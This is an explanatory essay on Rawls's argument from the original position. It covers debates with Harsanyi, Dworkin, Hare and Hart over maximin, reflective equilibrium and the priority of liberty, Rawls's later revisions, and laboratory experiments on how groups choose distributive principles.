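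The parties might have better grounds for assuming equal chances if gains and losses evened out over time. The economist Francis Edgeworth had argued that a policy of always maximizing utility is likely to serve each person best over many decisions. Rawls replies that this works only for small, independent decisions. Dropping a country's tariffs on imported food is not such a decision, because industrial workers get cheaper food while landowners may permanently lose their position.

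Rawls also questions whether the expected utility in Harsanyi's formula means anything. Normally a person rates all the outcomes by his own aims, but here u₁ reflects one person's aims and u₂ another's, and the chooser has none of his own. Harsanyi answers that the same psychological laws govern everybody, so with your biology and life history I would have your preferences, and I can try to estimate how satisfied I would then be. This gives some sense to comparing two people's satisfaction, but it does not explain why someone should regard becoming a person with quite different aims as a gain for himself.

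Rawls considers a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximizes average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen average utility in the original position even at the risk of being a slave. Rawls says the slaves would be wrong to reply that the slaveholder never took any such risk, because Rawls's own contract is equally hypothetical. They have to show that the parties would reject the slaveholder's principle.

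Rawls later relied less on the parties' ignorance of probabilities. In his 1974 "Reply to Alexander and Musgrave", he began to separate the reasons for the equal liberties from those for the difference principle. By 2001 he gave the condition about probabilities a "relatively minor role" and required only that the parties have no well-founded estimates. They know that their society could sustain a democracy, but not whether its people want one. Rawls's example is Germany between 1870 and 1945, which had the wealth and the educated citizens for democracy but not the political will. His main argument became that the parties are trustees, who may not gamble with the liberties of the people they represent in the hope of getting them more money.

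Gibbard asked whether this makes the argument utilitarian. The parties seem to have a utility curve that drops steeply below the guaranteed minimum and is nearly flat above it, and they could reach the same choice by maximizing expected utility. Rawls accepts calling this a utility function, since one can express any conception of justice as maximizing a "suitably doctored utility function". But he bases this one on what free and equal citizens need, regardless of what they prefer. The argument then depends on his claim that citizens cannot trade away certain interests, such as religious freedom, for any other benefit. Rawls admits that if a utilitarian denies this, the two sides have reached an impasse.

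### Between maximin and the average

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a position between Rawls's and Harsanyi's. The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but lets the parties be cautious. A cautious chooser starts from the worst outcome, which he is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a function r of his chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less. Taking the units in the table of three societies as utilities, the values are

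B: 12 + (2/3)² × 3 + (1/3)² × 10 = 14.4

C: 11 + (2/3)² × 19 + (1/3)² × 30 = 22.8

This is the same as weighting the worst-off, middle and best-off groups in the ratio 5:3:1. A chooser this cautious still prefers C to B, but he would prefer B to a society with shares of 6, 20 and 30, even though that society has a higher average. A chooser so cautious that he ignores any improvement that isn't certain would follow maximin.

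Because the parties choose for other people as well as themselves, Buchak thinks they should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The result is relative prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more the worse off a person is compared with others, but benefits to the rich still count. This fits many people's reaction to B and C better than either extreme. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that when policies have uncertain results, the method can recommend a choice that goes against every rational person's preference.

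In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) objects to the probabilities in Buchak's calculation. To obtain them, the parties must know how large each social class would be under every conception of justice on the list. Under average utility, this depends on what wages people would demand for necessary jobs, how much they value leisure and what technology is available, and Weithman doubts that anyone could work it out. Buchak had replied to this kind of objection in 2023, arguing that knowing the size of a class does not tempt anyone to favor their own, so the veil should allow this information if it were available. Weithman answers that the veil is meant to do more than prevent bias. In his view, first principles should hold for people simply as moral persons, and principles chosen using class sizes would depend on accidental facts about a particular society.

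That is a moral reason for hiding the probabilities, and it will not persuade someone who asks only for impartiality. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. This seems right, since decision theory can guide how the parties use probabilities but cannot settle whether a fair choice should allow them any.

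### What the parties can agree to

Rawls rejects the objection that an agreement adds nothing when the parties all reason alike. He replies that people can rationally choose more things than they can honestly agree to. A gambler who loses may do whatever he can to recover his losses, but someone who makes an agreement in good faith must expect to keep it even if it turns out badly for him. A party in the original position must therefore be willing to live by the principles whatever place in society they may assign him.

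The parties must choose principles they can honor whatever position they turn out to hold. Rawls calls the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment. Suppose a party accepts average utility and turns out to belong to a religious minority whose worship the majority has banned because the ban raises average welfare. He would have to regard the ban as just and support it for life, knowing that he could have had a principle that protected him. Rawls doubts that people can sincerely promise this. The two principles may also require sacrifices, such as the loss of privileges, but nobody risks his basic freedom under them.

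This argument does not depend on probabilities, so it answers Harsanyi better than the appeal to ignorance does. Even a small risk of an outcome one could not accept counts against making the promise. The argument works less well for the difference principle. The worst-off group has one unit less in C than in B, and it is hard to believe that this alone would make people unable to keep their word. Rawls can say that the poorest in C must accept less for the sake of people who already have more, which he considers an extreme demand. But the middle group could also complain in B, where its members have 15 units instead of 30 so that others can have one more.

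The publicity constraint gives the parties further reason to choose the two principles. Rawls thinks people tend to support institutions that visibly serve their own good, and under the two principles everyone can see that their institutions do this. In a utilitarian society, some people have to accept lower prospects over their whole lives because others gain more. They will stay loyal to that society only if they care a great deal about strangers, so Rawls expects it to be less stable.

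Rawls makes a similar argument about self-respect, meaning a person's sense that his plans are worth carrying out. Most people need others' respect to keep it. A society that publicly guarantees equal liberties, and allows the fortunate greater advantages only if the least fortunate also benefit, shows each citizen that his life matters. Someone whose society has lowered his prospects because others would gain more than he lost will find it harder to believe that his life matters.

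A utilitarian may answer that any loss of self-respect lowers average utility, so the calculation already includes it. If people are happier when society publicly follows Rawls's two principles, then a utilitarian should support doing so. Rawls replies that the parties are choosing the principles that citizens will openly use. If adopting the two principles would produce the highest average utility, the parties should adopt them, and it would be a mistake to call the resulting public morality utilitarian. This is a good reply to a utilitarian who wants his principle taught in schools and cited in courts, but it does not affect one who uses utility only to decide which principles people should believe in.

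Rawls connects self-respect with Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and never merely as means. In his view, a society uses people as means when it lowers their prospects to raise those of others who are better off. Harsanyi finds this forced, because using someone as a means normally involves using his body, abilities or perhaps property, and a person who fails to receive a resource he never owned has not been used. He adds that if refusing one person a small benefit did treat him as a means, refusing another person a large benefit for the first one's sake would be worse.

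### A penny for the poorest

A familiar objection to the difference principle is that it lets tiny changes at the bottom decide whether enormous changes at the top are allowed. A policy that gives the rich another billion dollars would be acceptable if it also raised the prospects of the poorest by a penny, but not if it lowered them by a penny. Rawls compares this to the gamble between $100 and a guaranteed cent, where he had agreed that following maximin eventually becomes irrational.

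Rawls replies that the difference principle is not meant for such cases, because they cannot arise in a society that also satisfies his other principles. Incomes come from an economy in which higher pay covers the cost of training and attracts people to demanding work, rather than being handed out in any combination someone chooses. With fair equality of opportunity, more people acquire the skills that earn the most, and their competition reduces the extra pay those skills bring. The incomes of the rich therefore cannot keep rising by vast amounts while those of the poor barely change.

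Rawls thinks it is acceptable to defend a principle with general facts like these, since the parties know them. But he had criticized utilitarians for relying on facts to rule out slavery. He answers that his view relies on them less, because the equal liberties are part of the principles themselves. This is true of liberty, but his reply about income depends on a prediction about how competitive economies behave. Even if the prediction is right, it rules out only the extreme cases. A choice like the one between B and C, in which the poorest lose one unit and everyone else gains at least fifteen, could still occur in a society with equal liberties and open careers.

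## How Rawls justified the argument and revised it after 1971

### Reflective equilibrium

Even if the parties would choose the two principles, real people can ask why that choice should matter to them. Rawls answered in 1971 that we already accept the conditions of the choice, or would accept them on reflection, and that the resulting principles fit the judgments about justice in which we have most confidence. When the conditions, principles and judgments all agree, we are in what he called reflective equilibrium.

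The idea goes back to Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which modeled ethics on inductive logic. Philosophers look for rules of evidence by studying the inferences of careful investigators, and Rawls proposed to look for moral principles by studying the decisions of competent judges. He defined these judges as people of at least normal intelligence who know the ordinary facts of life, keep an open mind and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. He left their moral opinions out of the definition to avoid arguing in a circle.

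Only some of a competent judge's decisions count as considered judgments. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have looked into the facts of a real dispute, and must feel certain. He must also decide without consciously applying an ethical theory, and other competent judges must agree with him about similar cases. The philosopher then looks for principles that would lead to the same verdicts in the same cases.

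A good principle should meet four tests. It should match the judgments, win acceptance in open discussion, and help to settle hard questions, such as the justification of punishment. It should also sometimes prevail when it conflicts with a judgment. For example, people often blame others for traits they could not have avoided, but many withdraw the blame once someone points this out.

By 1971 this last test had become central. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls relies only on his own judgments and the reader's, rather than those of a panel of judges, and he counts general convictions as well as verdicts on particular cases. *Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* traces a similar change in his early work, from seeking secure foundations to seeking coherence.

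Rawls describes the method as working from both ends. We start with a description of the original position that uses weak and widely shared conditions, work out what the parties would choose, and compare the result with our considered judgments. If they conflict, we can change either the description or the judgments. Rawls changed the description to deal with saving for later generations, because parties who cared only about themselves would have saved nothing. On pay, he instead asks readers to give up the common judgment that higher pay should go to morally better people, because on his account the purpose of unequal pay has nothing to do with moral worth.

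In this context, Rawls said he wanted to define the original position so that it gave the desired solution. He did not claim to have found a neutral starting point that happened to lead to liberal principles.

Rawls compares the theory to an account of grammar, which has to match the sentences that native speakers accept but may lead them to change their minds about a few. He contrasts both with astronomy, since we cannot change how the planets move to suit a more attractive theory. In the 2001 restatement, Rawls distinguished a narrow equilibrium, in which a person makes the fewest changes needed for consistency, from a wide one, in which the person has also weighed the leading rival theories and the arguments for them. Only wide equilibrium carries much weight as a justification.

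### Dworkin: an agreement nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday a man does not know what his painting is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he finds out that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, a talented person would have accepted the difference principle if he had not known about his talents, but that seems to be no reason to hold him to it now.

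Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes counts. A doctor may give blood to an unconscious man who would have agreed if awake, because the man's wishes at the time favored the treatment. But the parties choose without knowledge that real people have, so their case is more like the painting's.

Appealing to self-interest does not help either. Before a race, it may be in my interest to sell a ticket on an outsider for twice what I paid, but that does not entitle you to take it at that price when the horse is about to win.

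Rawls had anticipated part of this objection. In 1971 he asked why anyone should care about an agreement that never took place, and answered that the original position combines conditions we already accept. He later called it a "device of representation" that models fair conditions for an agreement between free and equal citizens and limits on the reasons they may give. A rich man may not defend low taxes on the ground that he is rich, so the parties do not know whether they are rich. On this account, citizens have reason to accept the principles because the conditions are sound, even though no one actually made the agreement.

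Dworkin saw a difficulty with this kind of answer. If principles that favor the talented are obviously unfair, we can reject them without imagining a contract. If they are not obviously unfair, we need some other reason to make the parties ignorant of their talents, since that ignorance changes which principles serve their interests. But we can be sure that a reason is bad without being sure that every principle it supports is unfair. For example, "I am talented" is a poor argument for low taxes, but there may be better ones. The veil prevents the parties from using the poor argument and lets them consider the others. We can therefore use the original position to move from fairly secure judgments about reasons to less obvious conclusions about principles.

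The reply answers the objection that the agreement binds nobody, but the agreement itself no longer justifies the principles. Someone who rejects one of the conditions, such as the rule that the parties may not know their religion, has made no promise that commits them to the principles.

Dworkin thought the contract was worth keeping because it shows what Rawls's theory assumes. The contract gives each person a veto, which would make no sense if the theory's basic aim were to maximize welfare or enforce duties. He concluded that the theory rests on a natural right to "equal concern and respect" in the design of institutions. Rawls did not accept this reading. In a 1985 essay, he said that he started from an ideal of citizens and society rather than from a right.

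### Hare: whose judgments?

The British philosopher R. M. Hare attacked the method itself in a 1973 review, "Rawls' Theory of Justice". He argued that Rawls adjusts his theory whenever it conflicts with his convictions, so it is not surprising that the finished theory agrees with them. If many readers also agree, Hare added, that may show only that Rawls is typical of his time and society. Rawls had made this criticism easier by writing that, for the purposes of the book, the views of author and reader are "the only ones that count".

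O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* (1976), replied that Rawls relies on consensus judgments, not on intuitions as such. O'Neil argued that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that every such procedure has to appeal to agreement at some point. Rawls makes a similar point at the end of the book, where he says that we justify something to people who disagree with us, or to ourselves when we are of two minds, so we have to begin from what both sides accept. A formal proof from premises the other person rejects would not justify anything to him.

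Dworkin thought critics like Hare had misunderstood the role of the judgments. He compared Rawls to a judge who looks for principles that justify earlier decisions and can guide new ones. The judge may set aside a precedent he cannot reconcile with the others, because officials should act on consistent principles that the public can examine, whether or not those principles describe a moral reality. If the judgments were observations of a moral reality, throwing out an awkward one would be like a naturalist erasing footprints that did not fit his theory.

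These replies defend the method against the charge that it can only reproduce the views Rawls started with. The method can overturn convictions, including Rawls's own, and a person in wide equilibrium has considered the best arguments for other views. But the replies do not show that everyone would reach the same equilibrium. Someone who starts with a firm belief in a natural hierarchy might hear all the arguments and still keep that belief. Rawls asked whether there is a single equilibrium but declined to speculate.

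Hare wanted to base ethics on the logic of moral words rather than on anyone's convictions. Rawls considered definitions too slender a basis for a theory of justice. But his own defense of the original position depends on agreement about the judgments it starts from, and utilitarians reject some that he treats as fixed.

### Freedom of conscience and the first case for priority

Freedom of conscience is one of these fixed points, and Rawls uses it as his main example of how the parties would reason about liberty. He assumes they know they have religious or moral obligations, but not what these are or whether most people in their society share them. They have to decide whether the dominant religion may suppress the others.

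Rawls argues that even a party who thinks he probably belongs to the majority would show that he did not take his convictions seriously if he gambled on it. Someone who regards an obligation as absolute will not risk having to abandon it, and will not give it up for a higher income. A father could also defend choosing equal liberty to a son who turned out to hold a different faith.

The government may still limit religious practice to protect public order, but only on evidence that everyone can assess. Thomas Aquinas had argued that if the state may execute counterfeiters, it may execute heretics, who corrupt the life of the soul. Rawls answers that the harm to souls is a matter of dogma and that ordinary reasoning cannot establish it. He had rejected the Inquisition's case on the same ground in 1951.

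The argument is strong for someone who mainly wants to practice his own religion, but weaker for someone whose religion also commands him to stop others from falling into error, because equal liberty guarantees that he will fail in that duty. Rawls replies that we cannot expect others to accept a lesser liberty or let us interpret their duties for them, so if the parties can agree on any principle, it must be equal liberty. This shows why the believer's principle could not win unanimous consent, but he may not think unanimous consent should decide the matter.

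Rawls says that similar reasoning supports the other liberties, though not always as forcefully, so he gives a further argument for the priority of liberty in general. As a society grows richer, people meet their most urgent needs, and extra income matters less to them. They also become better able to use their liberties and care more about them. He concludes that beyond some point it is irrational to accept less liberty for the sake of more wealth.

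This conclusion does not follow from the falling value of income. Suppose that losing the vote lowers a citizen's well-being by 10 units. If each extra $1,000 is worth 1 unit to her, $10,000 would make up for the loss. If she is richer and each $1,000 is worth only 0.1 unit, it would take about $100,000. The sum is larger but still finite, whereas lexical priority forbids the exchange for any sum. Rawls later admitted that this part of the book contained "a serious mistake" and rewrote it in 1975. In 1982 he explained that he should not have used the idea of declining value, because it is incompatible with a fixed ranking of interests.

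Rawls had a stronger argument about status. If people's standing depends on having more money than others, one person can rise only when someone else falls. Equal liberties can give everyone the same public standing, so the parties have reason to base self-respect on them and to refuse to trade them for economic gains. This supports a firm guarantee of equal liberty, but it relies on a prediction that people with secure rights will care less about their relative incomes.

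### Hart's objections and the 1982 answer

In 1973 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published "Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority", the most influential criticism of this part of the theory. He first objected to the phrase "most extensive", because liberties conflict and we often cannot settle the conflict by asking which arrangement contains more liberty. Rawls had mentioned rules of debate, which limit when people may speak so that everyone can be heard. Hart answered that such rules protect a liberty we consider more valuable rather than increase the amount of liberty, and that Rawls had given no standard for judging value.

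Hart also questioned the rule that a government may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty. Laws against libel protect reputations, and other laws protect privacy or the environment. Few people would call these laws unjust, but it is hard to describe them all as protecting liberty.

Hart's last objection was that some people would willingly give up some political rights, perhaps for a limited time, in exchange for a large rise in their standard of living. The parties do not know whether they are such people, so Hart saw no reason why self-interest should lead them to rule out the exchange forever. He suspected that Rawls was relying on his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who counts political activity among the chief goods of life.

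Rawls accepted much of this. In "The Basic Liberties and Their Priority" (1982), he replaced the "most extensive" system of liberty with a "fully adequate scheme" of equal basic liberties. The scheme is adequate if it secures the conditions that citizens need to develop and exercise their two moral powers. As Rawls summarizes the answer in the preface to the revised edition, there are two "fundamental cases":

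| Moral power | What citizens use it for | Liberties that protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of justice | Judging their society's basic structure by principles of justice | Political liberties and freedom of thought |
| Capacity for a conception of the good | Forming, revising and pursuing their aims in life | Liberty of conscience and freedom of association |

This lets Rawls settle conflicts between liberties by weighing how much citizens need each one to exercise these powers. Criticism of the government is central to the first case, so it has very strong protection. A false and damaging story about a private person contributes little to either, so a law against libel need not violate the principle. Rawls now also distinguished restrictions on speech from regulations such as rules of debate, which don't ban any opinion. He gave priority only to the liberties on the list, not to liberty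 as such.

The new account meets Hart's first two objections fairly well, although judges and legislators still have to decide how much liberty is adequate. Rawls answers the third by changing the parties' aim. They no longer simply seek as many primary goods as possible, but represent citizens whose highest interests lie in exercising the moral powers, so they may not trade away the conditions for exercising them. Hart was therefore right that the priority of liberty depends on an ideal of the citizen. Rawls now states that ideal openly, and it is broader than the one Hart suspected, because it also includes the freedom of people who take no interest in politics to live as they choose.

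### Two comparisons instead of one

Rawls also changed how he argued for the difference principle. In the preface to the revised edition, dated 1990 and published in 1999, he wrote that he should have had the parties make two comparisons. In the first, they choose between the two principles and average utility as the sole principle. In the second, they choose between the two principles and a mixed conception that keeps the equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility. The 2001 version of this mixed conception adds a guaranteed minimum. Rawls conceded that the case for the difference principle is "less evident" and unlikely ever to be as strong as the case for the equal liberties.

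The maximin argument depended on the parties' risk of losing their liberties. Under the mixed conception, a party keeps his liberties, his opportunities and a minimum income. He risks only income above that minimum, and a reasonable person might well take that chance. Harsanyi and another economist, Kenneth Arrow, had read the argument for the difference principle as relying on extreme caution. Rawls called this reading "not unreasonable" given how he had written the book, but said that such an argument would be very weak. He thought publicity and reciprocity provided better reasons for the principle.

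In 1971, Rawls had already found mixed conceptions much harder to argue against than utilitarianism. His main complaint was that they are incomplete. Someone who wants to maximize the average above a minimum has to say how high the minimum should be, and in practice he may set it wherever the difference principle would. Another mixed conception subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the shares are, from the average. The choice then depends on the multiple. In the earlier example, the three groups have shares of 10, 10 and 10 in society A, 12, 15 and 25 in B, and 11, 30 and 60 in C. Treating these shares as utilities gives the following scores:

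| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 17.3 | 33.7 | C |
| Average minus the standard deviation | 10 | 11.8 | 13.5 | C |
| Average minus 1.2 times the standard deviation | 10 | 10.7 | 9.5 | B |
| Average minus 1.5 times the standard deviation | 10 | 9.0 | 3.4 | A |

A small change in the multiple moves the choice from C to B, and a larger one moves it to equality, even though everyone is better off in B. Rawls is right that people who say they care about both the average and the spread have not said much. But a mixed conception can be precise. For example, a law could set the minimum at 60 percent of the median income. Rawls could fairly ask why the figure should be 60, but the absence of a number does not by itself make a definite rule better.

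Rawls also points out that mixed conceptions still require a measure of utility. One proposal scores each person's worst possible situation as 0 and the best as 1. Although this sounds impartial, it implies that society can raise total utility by teaching people to have simple desires, since they would then come closer to their maximum with fewer resources. Other scales lead to other policies, and choosing between them is already a moral decision. The difference principle avoids this problem by using primary goods.

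Reciprocity is a more direct reason. In the 2001 restatement, Rawls argues that if we start from equality, the better off should not gain at any point to the detriment of the worse off. A move from B to C violates this, but the mixed conception allows it as long as the poorest group's 11 units are above the minimum.

But reciprocity can also mean only that everyone does better than under equality, and C satisfies this weaker condition. To rule out C, Rawls needs the stronger version, which is already close to the difference principle. He supports it by claiming that nobody deserves their natural talents, so people who gain from them should do so on terms that those with the least can accept. This claim gives those who accept it a reason to choose B that does not depend on caution, but anyone who thinks people are entitled to most of what their talents bring will want an argument for the stronger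 version.

Rawls's argument from stability is about how people would feel under each view. A guaranteed minimum can prevent the resentment and violence that desperate poverty may cause, but Rawls thinks it may still leave people withdrawn and cynical because they do not see the society's principles as theirs. The difference principle is meant to give them a reason to feel that they belong, since any larger share for others has to benefit them too. In his view, the better off have less reason to complain because they have been lucky in their talents and still gain from cooperation. This is a plausible account of some people's alienation, but it is a psychological claim, and a generous minimum might prevent that alienation nearly as well.

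Rawls wished he had distinguished more sharply between a welfare state and a "property-owning democracy". A welfare state helps people after they have lost out and may leave most wealth in a few hands, whereas a property-owning democracy spreads capital and education widely from the start, so fewer people need help later. He thought the difference principle made most sense in a property-owning democracy or under liberal socialism, where citizens would see it as a rule for sharing the results of cooperation rather than as a form of relief.

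### Groups choosing in the laboratory

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested how real people choose between such principles, and reported the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992) and earlier articles. They put students in the United States, Canada and Poland into groups, usually of five. The students first studied four rules for distributing income: maximize the lowest income (a version of the difference principle), maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and maximize the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Each group then discussed the rules and tried to agree unanimously on one. Afterward, the experimenters assigned members at random to income classes and paid them according to the rule their group had chosen, so nobody knew during the discussion whether they would be rich or poor.

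Nearly four in five groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a floor, and almost none chose to maximize the lowest income. Groups that wanted a floor also had to agree on its amount, and they did, which suggests that the indeterminacy Rawls complained of need not prevent agreement in practice.

The experiments cannot show what the parties in the original position would choose. Rawls defines the parties by what they know and want, so their choice has to be worked out by argument. Unlike the parties, the students knew their own tastes and attitudes to risk. They were dividing modest sums for an afternoon, while the parties settle people's prospects for life. The students also chose only a rule for income, so the results do not bear on the priority of liberty.

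The results do bear on the other side of reflective equilibrium, the judgments people make when they have thought about a question and cannot favor themselves. Most of these students cared about the poorest but did not want to give them absolute priority, which is roughly the mixed conception. Rawls could ask them to reconsider given the arguments from reciprocity and stability, but he could not claim that the difference principle already matches what they think.
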